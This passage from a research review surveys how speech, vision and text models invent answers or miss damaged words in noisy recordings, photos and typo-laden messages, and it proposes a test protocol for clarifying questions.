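The most useful result for an assistant is that most models did considerably better when the noise also covered the moments just before and after the missing word. The researchers attribute this to a longer gap being easier to notice, though the narrow noise may sometimes have left a trace of the word. Telling the models to write a transcript before answering made little difference to most of them. The father's recording is therefore difficult because the tap drowns out one number and leaves a sentence that otherwise sounds complete.

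Models can also miss damage that affects the whole request. In one task, *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about what the speaker says in recordings that don't contain enough evidence for an answer. Ten of the eleven models scored below 10%, and the other scored nearly 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2%, but it also scored only 10% on yes-or-no questions about whether two voices overlapped, where random guessing would do better. Some of its low scores may therefore reflect the form of its replies rather than what it heard.

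### Clear recordings that don't contain the answer

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems on questions that a recording doesn't settle, even when it is perfectly audible. One system, Qwen2-Audio, takes in sound directly. The other uses Whisper to write a transcript and a text model to answer from it. The questions were typed, and the prompt told both systems to say so if the audio didn't provide the information.

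The first test used 100 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice. Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 17.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 61.7% of the answerable ones. For the system with a transcript, the rates were 2.5% and 6.7%. This suggested that the recordings contained enough information to determine when to decline, and that Qwen2-Audio did not use it.

The conclusion didn't hold for recordings of people. On 376 questions about passages that 40 people had read aloud, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 69.8% of the unanswerable questions, and the system with a transcript did so for 67.7%. The new questions were also harder, because their writers had tried to make the unanswerable ones look answerable.

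To separate the two changes, the researchers asked both systems the same 214 questions about the same passages, once in a synthetic voice and once in a human voice.

| System | Invented answers, synthetic voice | Invented answers, human voice | Right on answerable questions, synthetic voice | Right on answerable questions, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 79% | 72% | 88% | 80% |
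| Whisper and a text model | 11% | 66% | 86% | 72% |

The human voices hardly affected how often Qwen2-Audio invented answers, but they removed most of the other system's advantage. Whisper made more mistakes with them, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". A developer who tests a transcribing assistant only with synthetic speech could therefore overestimate how often it will correctly decline when people speak to it.

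The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on Qwen2-Audio's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote its first word. For the 235 unanswerable questions about human recordings, the probe predicted which ones Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway, with an AUROC of 0.77.

Comparing several answers from Qwen2-Audio didn't work. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per question, had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, because the model did the same thing all ten times on 92% of the questions, usually inventing an answer.

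The probe is promising but far from ready to use. Its AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.86, because only 25 of the 235 questions were ones the model would not answer. The researchers also tried 16 versions of the probe and reported the best, which probably inflates the reported score a little.

The researchers trained and tested the probe on people reading prepared text in English, so it does work on human voices. They didn't test it on spontaneous speech or speech with background noise, or check whether a probe trained on synthetic speech would work on human speech.

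An assistant would also need the probe not to flag answerable questions, which this test didn't measure. Probes that used only the model's activity for the audio did no better than chance, so the useful signal seems to arise where the model combines the recording with the question. The probe might therefore detect that a recording never mentions a dose but miss that the tap drowned one out.

### Marking the words it missed

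A model transcribing speech can also mark the parts it can't make out. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did this in examples from *You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026), which mainly studies whether a speaker's face affects how accurately models transcribe the same speech. From a sentence about historians' "generally negative view" of a Chinese general, it kept "Historians", "contemporaries" and "negative view of", and wrote "[unintelligible]" in four places.

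An assistant needs this because it shows which part to ask about. But Gemini didn't do it consistently. In another attempt at the same sentence, it mistook the English for Spanish and translated the Spanish it had invented. For a sentence about music, it wrote a long speech about converting cryptocurrency into cash. The paper doesn't report how often each of these happened.

Word error rate, the usual score for transcripts, gives no credit for marking a word as unintelligible. It counts the words a transcriber got wrong, left out or added, as a share of the words actually spoken. Writing "[unintelligible]" for "fifteen" is one error, and so is writing "fifty". A transcriber that explains at length that the recording is too noisy can have an error rate above 100%. Like the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this scoring gives a developer no reason to prefer a marked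 gap over a guess.

A developer could instead count marked gaps and wrong words separately. The instructions matter too. Nachesa and colleagues told Gemini to output only the transcription and to do its best with noisy audio, and never suggested marking words it couldn't hear.

### Accents and disfluent speech

Noise may affect some speakers much more than others. Nachesa and colleagues also measured Gemini's word error rate from audio alone, using 50 recordings for each of three English accent groups.

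| Accent | Little noise | Other voices in the background |
|---|---|---|
| US | 7% | 27% |
| UK | 9% | 34% |
| Indian | 7% | 43% |

In the original recordings, Gemini transcribed the Indian accents about as well as the American ones. With other voices in the background, it got 16 percentage points more of the words wrong for the Indian accents than for the American ones, a difference that a test in a quiet room would not have shown. The true difference could be much smaller, because the groups read different sentences on their own equipment and the margins of error are wide.

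Other users repeat sounds, restart sentences or pause for a long time. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 speech models 2,300 questions, first in fluent speech and then with nine kinds of interruption or noise. The table shows how much of their ordinary accuracy the models kept on average.

| Change to the question | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Pauses | 90% |
| Filler words such as "um" | 89% |
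| Repeated sounds and words, as in "ca-ca-capital" | 76% |
| A different question first, then a correction | 74% |
| Irrelevant talk first, then "Let's start over" and the question | 48% |

Models kept 95% of their accuracy when whole words were repeated, 72% when the first sound of a word was repeated, and 65% when sounds anywhere in a word were repeated. The last row of the table combines very different results, because most models either handled a restart well or failed almost completely.

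The speech was synthetic, so the study can't show how well the models understand people who stammer or have Parkinson's disease. It also gave credit only for correct answers. GPT-4o-audio kept at least 94% of its accuracy on eight of the nine changes but only 20% with white noise. If it responded to the noise by asking the user to repeat the question, that was much better than guessing, but it was scored the same as a wrong guess.

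Smaller studies of real patients suggest that speech recognition can omit speech or invent text, as well as get words wrong. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) found that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 38% for people with aphasia and 25% for other speakers. The worst results came from long passages that Whisper invented and from stretches of speech that it classified as silence. *WhisperD* (2025) similarly reports that, for people with dementia, Whisper produced no text when they spoke quietly and invented text when it could not recognize their words. In both cases, the assistant would receive a transcript with no sign that the person had said something else.

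### Typos and informal messages

Typed messages can be noisy as well. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' information in ways that should not affect the medical advice and compared the models' recommendations. HealthDay (2025) reports that typos, extra spaces and slang made the models more likely to recommend that patients look after themselves.

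Medical Economics quotes Gourabathina as saying that failing to recommend a visit when a patient needs one is much more harmful than recommending one when they don't. Extra white space raised the more harmful kind of error by more than 5% for female patients. The models were also more likely to reduce the care they recommended for women than for men, even after the researchers removed explicit signs of gender.

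*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or writing style changed.

Misspellings can change an assistant's advice without creating any doubt that the assistant could notice, so a clarifying question is little help. If a father types "shes had a feverr since tuesday", the message is complete and the assistant probably knows what every word means, but the spelling could still affect its answer. A developer could check for this by having the assistant answer both the original message and a corrected copy. If it advises seeing a doctor in one answer and waiting in the other, it should recheck the medical facts before replying.

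The tidying has to leave names and numbers unchanged. A program that corrects the spelling of a medicine's name might change it to that of a different medicine. If the father types "150 ml" for "15 ml", the message contains no spelling mistake, so the assistant can only catch the error by noticing that the amount is implausible and asking him to check it.

### Damaged pictures and documents

Models that read pictures also detect some kinds of damage much more readily than others. The test by Madhusudhan and colleagues, in which no system did well at both answering and declining, made questions unanswerable in several ways. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer for each, when it was prompted to reason step by step and warned of consequences for wrong answers.

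| Material | Change | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Science pictures | Part of the picture masked or cropped away | 26% |
| Science pictures | Picture blurred, darkened or partly covered | 43% |
| Science pictures | Contradictory or missing conditions, so that several answers fit | 46% |
| Science pictures | Question rewritten to need information that isn't there | 79% |
| Documents | Contradictory caption added, or a unit or currency swapped | 38% |
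| Documents | Question moved to a period that the document doesn't cover | 65% |
| Documents | Numbers or table columns altered | 71% |
| Documents | Text or whole pages hidden | 86% |

The two kinds of material aren't directly comparable, because Claude declined more often on documents in general. Within each kind, Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models decline when the problem is obvious, such as a missing page, but try to work around evidence that is present and damaged. This agrees with the effect of wider noise in *Pardon?*

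A cropped photo may be more dangerous than a blurry one. In OpenAI's example of a blurry pill bottle, the model can at least detect the blur and mention it. If the father photographs a bottle of syrup and cuts off the line that gives its strength, the rest of the label is still sharp, and the model may assume a common strength.

Sampling several answers was no more useful here than in the speech test. One version of Claude made ten attempts at each science question and declined if no answer appeared in a majority of them. It declined only 17% of the unanswerable questions and got fewer of the answerable ones right than Claude did with an ordinary prompt.

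### A test for noisy input

None of these studies follows a spoken request from the first damaged word to a corrected answer. *Pardon?* comes closest, but its questions are typed and nobody replies to the models. The following proposed protocol combines parts of these studies.

1. Record people making everyday requests in their own words. Include several accents, as well as people who stammer or have aphasia, Parkinson's disease or other conditions that affect speech.
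2. Add background noise to the same recording at several levels. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 they are equal, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech.
3. Make separate copies in which a short burst of noise covers either a critical word, such as "fifteen", or a harmless one, such as "please". The two bursts should be equally long and loud. Repeat this with longer bursts.
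4. Have people who haven't heard the original write down the important details of each copy. If they can still make out the number, the assistant should answer. If they can't, it should ask.
5. Let the assistant respond freely, and sort its replies into right answers, wrong answers, questions about the missing part, general requests to repeat and refusals.
6. If it asks, have the speaker reply, with the same noise still in the background. Check whether the assistant then gets the request right.

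Covering harmless words with noise tests whether an assistant asks for a repeat only when it has missed something it needs. If it asks in 90% of cases when the noise covers "fifteen" and in 85% when it covers "please", it is reacting to the noise rather than to the missing number. Its unnecessary requests would annoy anyone using it in a kitchen.

A single graph should show accuracy and repair against noise level. The table gives invented results for two assistants as background noise increases. "Asked" includes both questions about the missing part and general requests to repeat.

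| Noise level | Listeners who caught the number | A: right | A: asked | A: wrong | B: right | B: asked | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 100% | 96% | 1% | 3% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 decibels | 98% | 90% | 2% | 8% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 0 decibels | 60% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| −10 decibels | 5% | 9% | 11% | 80% | 4% | 91% | 5% |

A is right slightly more often at every level, so a test of accuracy alone would rank it first. But as the noise increases and both give fewer right answers, A gives more wrong ones, while B asks more questions. That makes B safer for a parent asking about a dose, though it asks a little too often at 10 decibels, where nearly all the listeners caught the number.

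The developer should draw this graph separately for each accent and each speech condition. An average over all users could look like B's results even if the assistant behaved like A with people who have aphasia. Each group also needs enough different speakers, because 400 recordings of the same four people mostly show how well the assistant understands those four. For people whose speech is hard to follow, the listeners in step 4 should include someone who knows the speaker well. Otherwise the test might count a request as unanswerable when it is only unanswerable to strangers.

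If the assistant works from transcripts, the developer should save them so that errors can be traced to the right component. If the recogniser misheard a number and wrote "fifty" without any mark of doubt, the recogniser needs fixing, but if the transcript contained "[unintelligible] millilitres" and the assistant calculated a dose anyway, the language model needs fixing.

The same design works for typed messages and photos. A typo can be in "please" or in the name of the medicine, and a thumb can cover the maker's logo or the syrup's strength.
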